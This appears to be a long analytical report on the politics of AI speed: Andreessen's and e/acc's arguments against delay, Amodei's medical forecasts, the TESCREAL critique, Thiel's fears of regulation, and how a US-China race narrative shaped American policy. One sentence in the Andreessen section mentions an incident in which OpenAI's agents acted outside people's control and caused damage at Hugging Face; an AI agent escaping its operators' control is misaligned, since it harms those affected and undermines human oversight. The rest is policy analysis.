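In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen forecast that every child would have an infinitely patient AI tutor, that scientific discovery and wages would grow much faster, and that wars would be less deadly because commanders would get better advice. He also forecast that AI would help people take on challenges from curing all diseases to travelling between stars. He gave no dates or probabilities, so these forecasts would be hard to disprove.

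He argued carefully for some of his other claims. He wrote that intelligence improves health, income and most other outcomes, so more of it should improve them further. On jobs, he used the standard economic argument that machines make goods cheaper, buyers spend what they save on other things, and that spending creates new work. He also accepted that AI would help criminals and hostile governments, and proposed enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. These arguments are more about whether AI will be good for people once it exists than about how much harm a delay would do.

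Andreessen mostly asserted that AI would not cause extinction. He called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a "category error", because AI is code that people own and control, and because it is not alive and so has no goals. But a system can be misaligned without being alive. And in the Hugging Face incident, people were not controlling OpenAI's agents, though the damage was nowhere near extinction. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, noticed that it describes AI as infinitely compassionate when it is teaching children, but as only a computer program when somebody worries about it.

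Andreessen's demand for evidence is fairer. He asked those who predict extinction what observation would prove them wrong and how anyone would know danger was near. He complained that they mostly had no answer, and some still don't. But he treated the lack of a decisive test as a reason to put the risk at zero, when it is a reason to be uncertain about the risk.

Four months later, Andreessen (2023) went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Much of the manifesto is written as a list of beliefs, and Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, counted 113 uses of "We believe" in its 5,200 words.

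Andreessen's manifesto partly answers suspicion of his motives by citing the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates, while the rest goes to society. If AI follows the same pattern, a delay costs the public about fifty times as much as it costs people like Andreessen. But Nordhaus studied technologies that posed no risk of killing their users, so his estimate can't help anyone decide how much risk to accept.

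When Andreessen calls slowing AI murder, he assumes that any slowdown would hold back medicine. But a limit on training the largest new models would still let doctors and biologists use existing ones. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen made of the lives that AI could end. If failing to save people is murder, then exposing them to a deadly risk must be too. Each percentage point added to the risk of extinction means 82 million deaths on average, more than the number of people who die from all causes in a year. Andreessen avoids this conclusion only because he has already dismissed the risk.

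Andreessen thus keeps the half of Bostrom's argument that says a vast future makes speed valuable. He wrote that the population could easily grow to 50 billion, and then far beyond as people settle other planets. His manifesto treats the other half, the concern with existential risk, as an enemy. He put "existential risk" first in a list of names under which, he claimed, a "demoralization campaign" has attacked technology for six decades. In the June essay, he described people paid to spread panic about AI and linked, among other pages, to a grant announcement from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed.

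Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was listening to Andreessen and would have him as a star guest at his next forum on AI. Andreessen's firm later helped fund a super PAC, a political committee that can spend without limit, to support candidates who favour light regulation.

### Effective accelerationism

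Andreessen ended the manifesto with a list of "patron saints" in place of citations. Two of them, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, were pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear AI. RealClearBooks' *Where Has the Left’s Technological Audacity Gone?* (2025) traces e/acc to a ten-point post in 2022, which forecast "the next evolution of consciousness" and "silicon-based awareness". Forbes later identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had founded a company to make AI hardware, so he too had money at stake.

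The founders based their argument on physics. They wrote in 2022 that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy, that life and markets are examples, and that people should help this process along by building larger and smarter civilisations. The physics is speculative. Even if it were right, it would not settle what people ought to do, because a process can follow natural laws and still be harmful, as epidemics do.

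They also declared no particular allegiance to biological life. Andreessen, by contrast, insists that machines serve people and calls the union of markets and technology perhaps the most "pro-human thing there is". Someone who would be content for machines to succeed humanity may not regard human extinction as much of a loss and has no need to compare lives saved with lives risked, but an accelerationist who cites cancer patients as a reason not to delay does have to make that comparison.

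### Amodei's medical forecasts

Amodei, who now wants to slow down, gave the most detailed account of what people might lose through a delay. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he used "powerful AI" to mean systems smarter than a Nobel prizewinner across most relevant fields. Within five to ten years of its arrival, he expected biology and medicine to make the progress that humans alone would have made in 50 to 100 years. He thought this could include treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, the elimination of most cancer, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years.

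Amodei argued that a huge supply of skilled AI researchers could multiply the rate of discovery in biology by ten or more. He reasoned that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, have driven much of the field's progress. A small number of researchers tend to make these discoveries, often more than one each, and some could have come many years earlier. The pattern he described is real, but the multiplier is his own judgment.

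He also listed what would hold AI back: experiments on cells and animals take time, good data are scarce, and clinical trials and human institutions move slowly. He expected trials to go faster for drugs that work very well, as they did for the Covid vaccines. These bottlenecks affect how long a slowdown in AI would delay cures. If hospitals and trials limit how quickly cures reach patients, governments could use a year of slower AI progress to speed up the trials, and cures would then be delayed by less than a year.

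The essay mostly described what could happen if things went well. It also proposed an "entente" of democracies that would keep the lead in AI, but it did not argue for maximum speed. Amodei wrote that he focused on risks because they were what stood between humanity and the future he described.

### One root for utopia and extinction

Gebru and Torres regard the people who promise utopia and the people who warn of extinction as members of one family. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google in a dispute over a paper on language models and then founded the research institute DAIR with money from foundations. Émile Torres is a philosopher and a former longtermist. In *The TESCREAL bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024, they argued that seven overlapping movements drive much of the pursuit of AGI:

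- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human abilities and lengthen life
- extropianism, which looks forward to settling space and creating many kinds of "posthuman" minds
- singularitarianism, which expects people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon
- cosmism, which is close to extropianism
- rationalism, a community that tries to improve how people reason, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky
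- effective altruism
- longtermism

The link to eugenics is partly historical. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and transhumanists hope to improve it with technology. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. The summary of DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that racism, ableism and other attitudes that motivated the eugenicists are still widespread among those building AGI. It says these attitudes lead to systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability.

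The ideology's history is easier to establish than its effect. AI systems harm marginalised groups, but biased training data and commercial haste would cause many of those harms even if nobody at the companies had heard of transhumanism. To show that the ideology is responsible, Gebru and Torres would need cases in which developers who held these beliefs acted differently from developers who only wanted to make money.

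The claim about a common root is more persuasive. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argued that AI "boosters and doomers" have common origins in these ideologies, and elsewhere called the effective altruists' and the accelerationists' visions of the future "more or less identical". *Astronomical Waste* supports this, because Bostrom based both his argument for haste and his argument for caution on the same picture of a supercluster full of simulated minds. The paper also supports a moral complaint that Torres makes about longtermism, which is that if every possible person counts equally, the deaths of everyone now alive are a tiny part of what makes extinction bad.

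Ozy Brennan acknowledged in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders would find strange, including that human minds aren't unique and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Writing in Asterisk, a magazine with roots in effective altruism, Brennan compared the two men to Republicans and Democrats, who fight over almost everything while taking liberal democracy for granted. But Brennan objected that Torres treats people who accept one of the seven beliefs as if they accepted all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

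The supposed members of the family hold opposing views on whether to build AI. Yudkowsky would halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen calls delay murder. Many longtermists also want a slowdown, for the reason Bostrom gave. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which would put Torres closer to Yudkowsky on this question than Andreessen is. The label may help explain where people got their picture of the future, but it doesn't predict whether they would speed AI up or stop it.

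The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* complained that anyone can discredit an idea by grouping it with bad ones. This is a little unfair to Gebru and Torres, who give historical reasons for their grouping. But a shameful origin doesn't make a claim false. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two leading eugenicists, developed much of the statistics of correlation, and scientists still use it because it works. Whether AGI would cure cancer or kill everyone depends on the technology and on what people do with it. The history is still a good reason to examine inherited ideas, for example what AI developers mean by "intelligence" and whose lives they picture when they describe a better future.

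Gebru and Torres answered the argument about delay more directly when they urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks, with safety protocols for each, instead of AGI. If specialised systems can deliver most of the promised medical advances, far fewer people would die because of a halt to AGI than Andreessen supposes. Amodei's forecast counts against this possibility because it relies on AI that can do the whole job of a scientist. Much of the harm from delay depends on how much of medicine needs AGI, which is a factual question.

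### Regulation as the catastrophe

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, fears the people who would prevent a catastrophe more than he fears the technology. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, he suggested that the Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about existential risk and the need to regulate it. That autumn, Thiel gave private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. The Washington Post, which obtained recordings, reported that he described this century's Antichrist as someone who wants to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples.

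Without the theology, Thiel's argument is that only a world government could stop dangerous research everywhere, and that nobody could ever escape or overthrow it. He doesn't deny that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI could be disastrous. But a permanent worldwide tyranny is also an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, so he shares that concept with the people he attacks. (He was once a major donor to Yudkowsky's research institute.) His fear also has some basis in their writings. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argued that some technologies might be so destructive that civilisation could survive them only with far more preventive policing and stronger global governance.

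Andreessen had made a secular version of the argument in 2023, writing that AI is like air and that stopping it might take a world government that monitored every computer. Training a frontier model, however, takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find without searching anyone's home. International inspectors already monitor nuclear material without a world government. Thiel's worry is stronger over the long run. If developers keep finding ways to build dangerous systems with less computing power, the authorities would have to watch more people to enforce the same ban. That is a reason to be wary of a permanent ban, but it has little bearing on a safety test or a pause of a year or two.

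Douthat also objected that a would-be world ruler might be delighted with the surveillance and military technology Palantir had already built. Thiel replied that he didn't think that was what he was doing. His answer leaves open how a government he did not trust would use the tools.

In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the concentration of power in the technology industry, called AGI "the argument to end all arguments". It meant that AGI is such an abstract and absolute goal that it takes priority over every other aim and every other way of reaching those aims. One of its examples was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had said that the world would miss its climate targets anyway and that he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than constrain AI.

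Any limited downside looks small beside an unlimited benefit, whether it is a power station's emissions or a weaker safety rule. Warnings of extinction can also make the downsides of preventing it look small, so AI Now's criticism applies to some of Andreessen's opponents too. The criticism doesn't show that the benefits are imaginary, and a cure for Alzheimer's disease might well justify using a great deal of electricity. But to weigh a particular rule, a government needs to know which treatments the rule would delay and for how long, and neither of Andreessen's essays gives an example.

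## How a race with China became a premise of American policy

In his 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen also argued for developing AI quickly because "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance and the West would not. By then, officials in Washington had been hearing versions of that warning for six years and had started to act on it.

### China's 2017 plan

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan for AI. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan called for China to be "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020, to lead the world in "some technologies and applications" by 2025, and to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The council described AI as a new focus of international competition and wanted a first-mover advantage. It also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic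 theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

Eric Schmidt described the plan to a security conference that November. He had run Google, still chaired its parent company Alphabet, and headed an outside board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. According to CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he said that "by 2025 they will be better than us" and that by 2030 "they will dominate the industries of AI", and he attributed both claims to the Chinese government. His account of the 2030 goal was defensible, because the council did write of occupying "the commanding heights of AI technology", but he overstated the 2025 goal, which claimed a lead only in some technologies.

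Asked about the next five years, Schmidt said the American lead would continue and that China might be about level by the end. But the headline of Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented his paraphrase of a Chinese target as his own prediction. The same article reported that he disliked the term "arms race", partly because he thought it wrong to define AI as a weapon.

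He did like the comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 led the United States to create NASA. He wanted a national strategy, more money for basic research and easier immigration for foreign scientists, including Iranians. The country's motive could be fear or a wish to lead. "I don't care how we get there," he said. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center later described the defeat of the world's best Go player by a program from Google's DeepMind as China's Sputnik, and Xi Jinping's targets as a path to dominance.

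The plan's translators read it more cautiously. In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues' *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017), Rogier Creemers compared the plan to a list for Santa, with little about how China would achieve its goals apart from spending money. He thought it was a mistake to see the plan merely as a bid for world domination, because its drafters were mostly concerned with problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country. His co-author Elsa Kania put more weight on the rivalry, writing that China's leaders saw AI as a core part of international competition and that the army would try to use civilian advances. Schmidt was therefore describing a real competitor, though he added a timetable for America's defeat.

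### How companies and the Pentagon used the threat

Mark Zuckerberg cited competition from China when the Senate asked him about legislation in April 2018. He was testifying after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. When Senator Orrin Hatch asked what legislation would help, Zuckerberg suggested clearer privacy explanations and more control for users, according to the U.S. Senate transcript. He also accepted that companies should get special consent for features such as face recognition, but said that American companies must be able to innovate there or "we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

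A photographer caught Mark Zuckerberg's notes, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case a senator proposed splitting up Facebook. Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* contrasted this with his years of courting Beijing, when he jogged through its smog, lectured in Mandarin and reportedly had Facebook develop censorship software. The change of tone suggests that the argument was convenient, but it could still be true. China had three face-recognition companies worth a billion dollars each, and the United States had none. Quartz attributed this largely to the backing of the Chinese government, which used the technology to watch the public. That is a reason to doubt whether the United States should want to win this contest.

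The Pentagon needed technology companies' help, but in 2018 Google's staff protested against Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to analyse images. Google then banned the use of its AI in weapons and kept the ban until 2025. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

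Defence contractors, which stood to gain from government spending on AI, made the case more bluntly. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, has argued that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, that Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022, and that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon might have bought the software without any talk of China, so the timing doesn't prove that the warnings worked.

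By 2019 the theme had reached the Democratic presidential debates, where Pete Buttigieg warned that China could soon "run circles around us". The Intercept objected that nobody had explained what beating China at AI would involve. It noted that the city of Tianjin, whose AI budget worried American analysts, was using the money to watch its residents, and concluded that "second place sounds more than fine". That argument is good for surveillance but weak for cyberattacks or weapons, where coming second could get people killed. The lack of a definition also helped anyone with something to sell, because any contract or waived rule could count as progress towards beating China.

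Military language was already widespread by then. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications and traces the phrase "AI cold war" to a Wired article of October 2018. It describes the phrase's effect as securitisation, in which governments treat another state as a threat serious enough to justify exceptional measures. Some of the scholars reviewed defended this, because the same AI can serve civilian and military purposes and rival armies were investing in it. Others recalled the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap" of the first Cold War, when American officials based policy on inflated estimates of Soviet strength.

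### Schmidt's commission

In 2018, Congress used a defence bill to create an official inquiry into the race, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), with Schmidt as chair. The Washington Times (2021) reported that members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners. The 15 commissioners included technology company heads, academics and national security officials.

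The NSCAI published its final report in March 2021. Its chair and vice chair wrote, "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." The commission wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. It also recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. VentureBeat reported that the commissioners called $40 billion for research a "modest down payment" and envisioned hundreds of billions in federal spending. But the commission thought the United States could compete with China without ending joint research or all trade in technology, Klein reported in the South China Morning Post.

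Several commissioners came from an industry that stood to receive the money, which is a reason to check their figures. It isn't proof of bad faith, since most people who understood AI well in 2018 worked for companies, and a commission without them would have known less. A public body had now adopted as its finding what Schmidt said on stage in 2017, and had attached a budget to it.

In NSCAI's *Chapter 9*, the commissioners still described a broad rivalry, arguing that the nation with the most resilient and productive economy would be best placed to lead the world. A country can fall behind in that kind of contest and recover, as the United States did after Sputnik.

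### Export controls and the people behind them

In October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration imposed export controls that restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer, citing a Wired investigation, traces much of the effort behind the controls to people who had worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and worked at Schmidt's commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became technology advisers in the White House.

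The race narrative appears to have contributed to the controls. The commission had recommended something close to them, and people who shared its outlook were in office to carry out the recommendation. According to Transformer, the controls also came partly from a fear that the first country to reach AGI would dominate irreversibly. But the policy didn't need that fear, because a government could want to keep the best chips from a rival's army without considering AGI. He and Heeks describe the policy as a response to perceived threats from Chinese cyber operations and military power.

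One donor funded both some of the race's architects and a prominent account of what they did wrong. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and concerned with global catastrophes, funded CSET, the research organisation RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It had once given OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Transformer names all these ties and discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its own main funder and supports the centre where the article's author works. The article criticises the foundation's grantees more harshly than a loyal grantee would, which counts in its favour, but its readers should still know about the shared funding.

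### From rivalry to a race to AGI

In 2015, Sam Altman proposed a Manhattan Project for AI in his email to Musk. Two years later, he warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that the Chinese project "was just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites.

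After ChatGPT, the idea found a better audience. Transformer describes three beliefs that spread among people who worked on AI policy in Washington:

- short timelines, meaning that AGI is only a few years away
- fast takeoff, meaning that AI will improve very quickly once it reaches a certain level
- decisive strategic advantage, or lasting dominance for whoever gets there first

Officials who believe in fast takeoff have a reason to fight over leads that would hardly matter in shipbuilding or medicine. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, and that AI able to do AI research makes progress ten times faster. The United States would get that AI first and have six months at the higher speed before China did. Its lead would grow from six months' worth of progress to five years' worth, measured at the old rate.

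In the same example, speed alone does not give America a permanent lead. Once China has its own AI researchers, it also moves ten times faster and reaches the position America held six months earlier. If nothing else changes, the gap in calendar time never exceeds six months. The lead becomes permanent only if AI progress keeps accelerating, or if the leader uses its advantage to stop the follower, for example by disabling its data centres. A decisive strategic advantage therefore depends partly on whether a government chooses to take it.

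Short timelines make the race with China urgent for people now in office and make export controls look better. If AGI is three years away, keeping chips from China for that long could decide the race. If it is thirty years away, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls give it a reason to. Axios reported in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials about AI "came back to China".

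The two best-known versions of this reasoning are essays from 2024. In one of them, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente", an idea he credited to a draft from RAND. A group of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. They could then use their superior military as a threat and a share in AI's economic benefits as a reward. According to Transformer's summary, authoritarian countries would get the benefits if they became liberal democracies.

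The entry argument works only if careful developers have a lead, and the entente strategy would give them one. If chip controls hold China back, democracies can spend some time on safety. But the strategy also requires them to scale up fast, and it gives Beijing a strong reason to avoid being the country that receives the offer. Amodei presented the strategy as a way to a good outcome for the world, but a Chinese official would see a plan to outgun his government and then dictate terms. People in a democracy may well prefer it to an autocracy winning.

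Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that AI could settle the balance of power between countries. He expected China's leaders to grasp the importance of AGI, and wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing infrastructure and power supply. Soon afterwards he launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP. According to Transformer, it manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

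The fund profits if governments and companies follow his advice. But a sincere believer with financial ambitions might set up the same fund, because anyone who expects a vast build-out of data centres should expect their suppliers to do well. His investments show that he takes the forecast of a build-out seriously. They are much weaker evidence that China would win without one, since the suppliers get paid whoever wins.

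### One slogan, two opposite policies

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that alarmed American developers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the release showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to drop an order that "hamstrung American AI companies".

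The new administration still described AI as a race but defined winning differently. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and standards. Trump's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 opened by stating that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It proposed to do this by exporting American technology, removing regulations, building data centres faster and buying more AI for the government, above all for the military.

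| | Biden administration | Trump administration in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What winning meant | Keeping China from reaching the most powerful AI first | Having the world use American AI |
| Role of AGI | Senior officials increasingly worried about it | Several officials denied that it was near |
| Advanced chips | Deny them to China | Spread American hardware as widely as possible |
| Company with a similar view | Anthropic | Nvidia |
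| How the policy could backfire | China builds a chip industry of its own | China trains powerful models on American chips |

Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic wanted tighter controls, and Amodei warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Each company asked for the policy that suited its business. Nvidia sells chips and loses a large market when it can't sell them to China. Anthropic buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers, who would have less of it under tighter controls.

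Whatever their interests, who is right depends on questions of fact, including how soon AGI will come and how quickly Chinese companies could replace American chips if they had to. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to push China into making its own, which is sensible if AGI is distant but reckless if it is close. The military reason for denying China chips holds in either case, so rejecting the idea that AGI is close weakens the argument for controls but doesn't remove it.

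The two administrations differed much less on building AI at home. The AI Now Institute points out that Biden's executive order and national security memorandum already sought wide government adoption of AI and easier construction of infrastructure, with some conditions on clean energy and security. Trump removed the conditions. According to AI Now, industry had used the race since the mid-2010s mostly to argue against regulation, but in the two years before the institute's 2025 report the race also became an argument for subsidies, investment and export controls. Chip sellers such as Nvidia and data centre companies such as Oracle lost customers abroad because of the controls, while AI developers at home kept government support whichever definition of winning the race prevailed.

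### How common the language is

Researchers at CSET, whose alumni had helped design the chip controls, also measured how often the American press described AI as a race. For *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They counted a use of the "competition frame" when a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "rivalry" or "battle" appeared within 20 characters of the mention.

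The result was lower than the fame of the phrase would suggest. The researchers found 1,702 uses, and in 2020 the frame appeared in 1.3% of articles about AI. That still put it ahead of the other three ways of talking about AI that they tracked:

| Frame | Uses, 2012 to 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A competition between countries or companies | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| A force that leaves people without work | 688 | 0.5% |
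| An economic gold rush | 670 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 0.2% |

The method probably misses a good deal, because a writer can describe a race without using any of the listed terms within 20 characters, or three or four words, of "AI". It also counts uses unrelated to China, since the frame includes competition between companies. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for 509 of the 1,702 uses, or 30%. Many of those were presumably companies boasting about their market position.

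The share of AI articles that described AI as a race peaked in 2015, two years before China published its AI plan, so the plan can't have introduced the language of a race to American newspapers. After it was published, people who already used that language could point to an opponent with stated targets.

In an earlier, smaller study, CSET examined who used the race frame and why. Its researchers searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, and found that most writers who used the frame did so to explain the world rather than to call for change. In the United States, the people most associated with calls for change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. These people wrote the budgets or hoped to benefit from them, which helps explain how a phrase found in about one AI article in 75 could guide national policy. The researchers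 also warned that belief in an arms race could lead great powers to neglect safety.

Later work has looked at speech instead of newspapers. In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) criticised earlier studies of political metaphor for their inconsistent definitions and methods, and proposed a new method. Stone's *International AI Narratives Research* sampled 300,000 words from politicians, officials, companies, campaigners and others talking about AI in the EU, Britain and the United States, and found that the race was one of four dominant metaphors. Industry speakers used it consistently, while campaigners and academics kept changing their metaphors. Stone's figures can't be compared with CSET's to show a trend, because the two measured different things, and a speaker can call AI a race without meaning a race against China. OpenAI plainly meant China in its submission to the Trump administration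 on the *AI Action Plan*. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of the country in it, with at least one in every policy proposal.

### Older fears of Asia

McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) argues that the AI race narrative owes some of its power to ideas about ethnicity. McInerney finds two older ideas in American coverage. One is the "clash of civilisations", the political scientist Samuel Huntington's theory that culture would be the main source of conflict after the Cold War. The other is the "Yellow Peril", a long-standing Western fear of being invaded or dominated by Asia, which treats Asian people abroad as extensions of a hostile state.

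Some accounts of the race present it as a contest between civilisations. A journalist who worked with Schmidt's commission traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius and wrote of the "docility" of Chinese citizens. In 2023 an American general, Richard Moore, suggested that the United States would use military AI more ethically because "our society is a Judeo-Christian society, and we have a moral compass". Anyone who accepts this view has little reason to seek an agreement with China, because governments can bargain over weapons or trade but not over which civilisation they belong to.

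McInerney supports the second idea with history. In the 1980s many Americans feared that Japanese technology would overtake their own. In 1982 two men who blamed Japan for layoffs in the car industry beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, to death in Detroit. McInerney compares this with the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. MIT Technology Review found that 88% of the people charged under it were of Chinese heritage.

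McInerney gathered the material through daily Google alerts for phrases such as "AI arms race" and picked out relevant articles by their headlines. The work was for AI Now's timeline of the arms race, so the two critics are not independent of each other. The German foundation Stiftung Mercator funded the research. This method can show that influential people use such language and how it resembles earlier scares, but not how common it is, because nobody counted the articles that lacked it. It also can't show that racial fear produced the chip controls, which had a military rationale too.

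The theory is also hard to test against individual speakers. McInerney writes that Western stereotypes portray Asia as both technologically backward and frighteningly advanced, so both disdain and admiration for Chinese engineers fit the theory. Schmidt may have been correcting a stereotype or repeating one when, in his 2017 speech, he warned his audience against prejudice about China's schools and said that Asian programmers tended to win coding contests.

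The comparison with Japan is McInerney's best evidence. Japan was a democracy and a military ally, yet Americans feared its success intensely, so the fear doesn't depend on the rival being authoritarian or hostile. China is authoritarian and a military competitor, which gives Americans reasons for concern that they didn't have about Japan in the 1980s. But those reasons apply to the Chinese state, and civilisational language extends them to a whole people. That language has outlasted the period McInerney studied. After DeepSeek's release in 2025, Palantir's technology chief told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China", and Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, found many commentators treating the contest as a battle for the future of human progress.

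## Whether the race exists as described

The race narrative combines four claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

1. China is trying to reach AGI before the United States does.
2. The two countries are close.
3. The first to arrive will gain a lasting advantage.
4. The contest is mainly between states, not companies.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin called the competition with China real but thought key parts of Washington's account of it needed a closer look. A country can have a serious rival without racing it to AGI.

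### What China is trying to do

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has argued most directly that China isn't racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which Amadori and colleagues quote at length, he wrote that the story of the two countries racing to dominate the world "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He argued that there is no race if only one side is trying to win, and that hardly anyone outside the West promotes the stronger versions of the story. He added that many who do promote it stand to gain through investments, looser regulation or influence.

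Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that the US and China compete, but he objects to the idea that China is racing to superintelligence in order to turn it into lasting dominance, which he calls "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He also warns that people with very different expectations could support the same policies. Some want their country to win because they expect superintelligence, while others think superintelligence is a fantasy but still want to lead in an important technology. He considers this dangerous, and asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had disagreed wildly about what the bombs could do.

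China's published plans mostly support him. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, most urgently to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. China's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, mentions AGI only to say that China will "explore" its "development paths". The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that outthinks people.

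The government's actions fit these documents. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent. Transformer found no concerted attempt by the government to centralise computing power, which a state-led drive for AGI would need. A secret project is possible, but it would have to take a large share of a limited supply of chips from companies that want them. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) described officials as focused on spreading AI through the domestic economy in forms they can "monitor and steer".

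These accounts are not fully independent, since Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote two of them and co-wrote the study on which Transformer based much of its article. But anyone can check the Chinese plans, and other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities.

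Chinese companies' goals are more ambitious than the state's plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in AI that improves itself. The forum writer jacquesthibs (2026) wrote in *Trump on superintelligence* that by November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". The writer's impression was that Chinese companies had come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they are pursuing the technology that worries Washington without expecting it to bring dominance over other countries.

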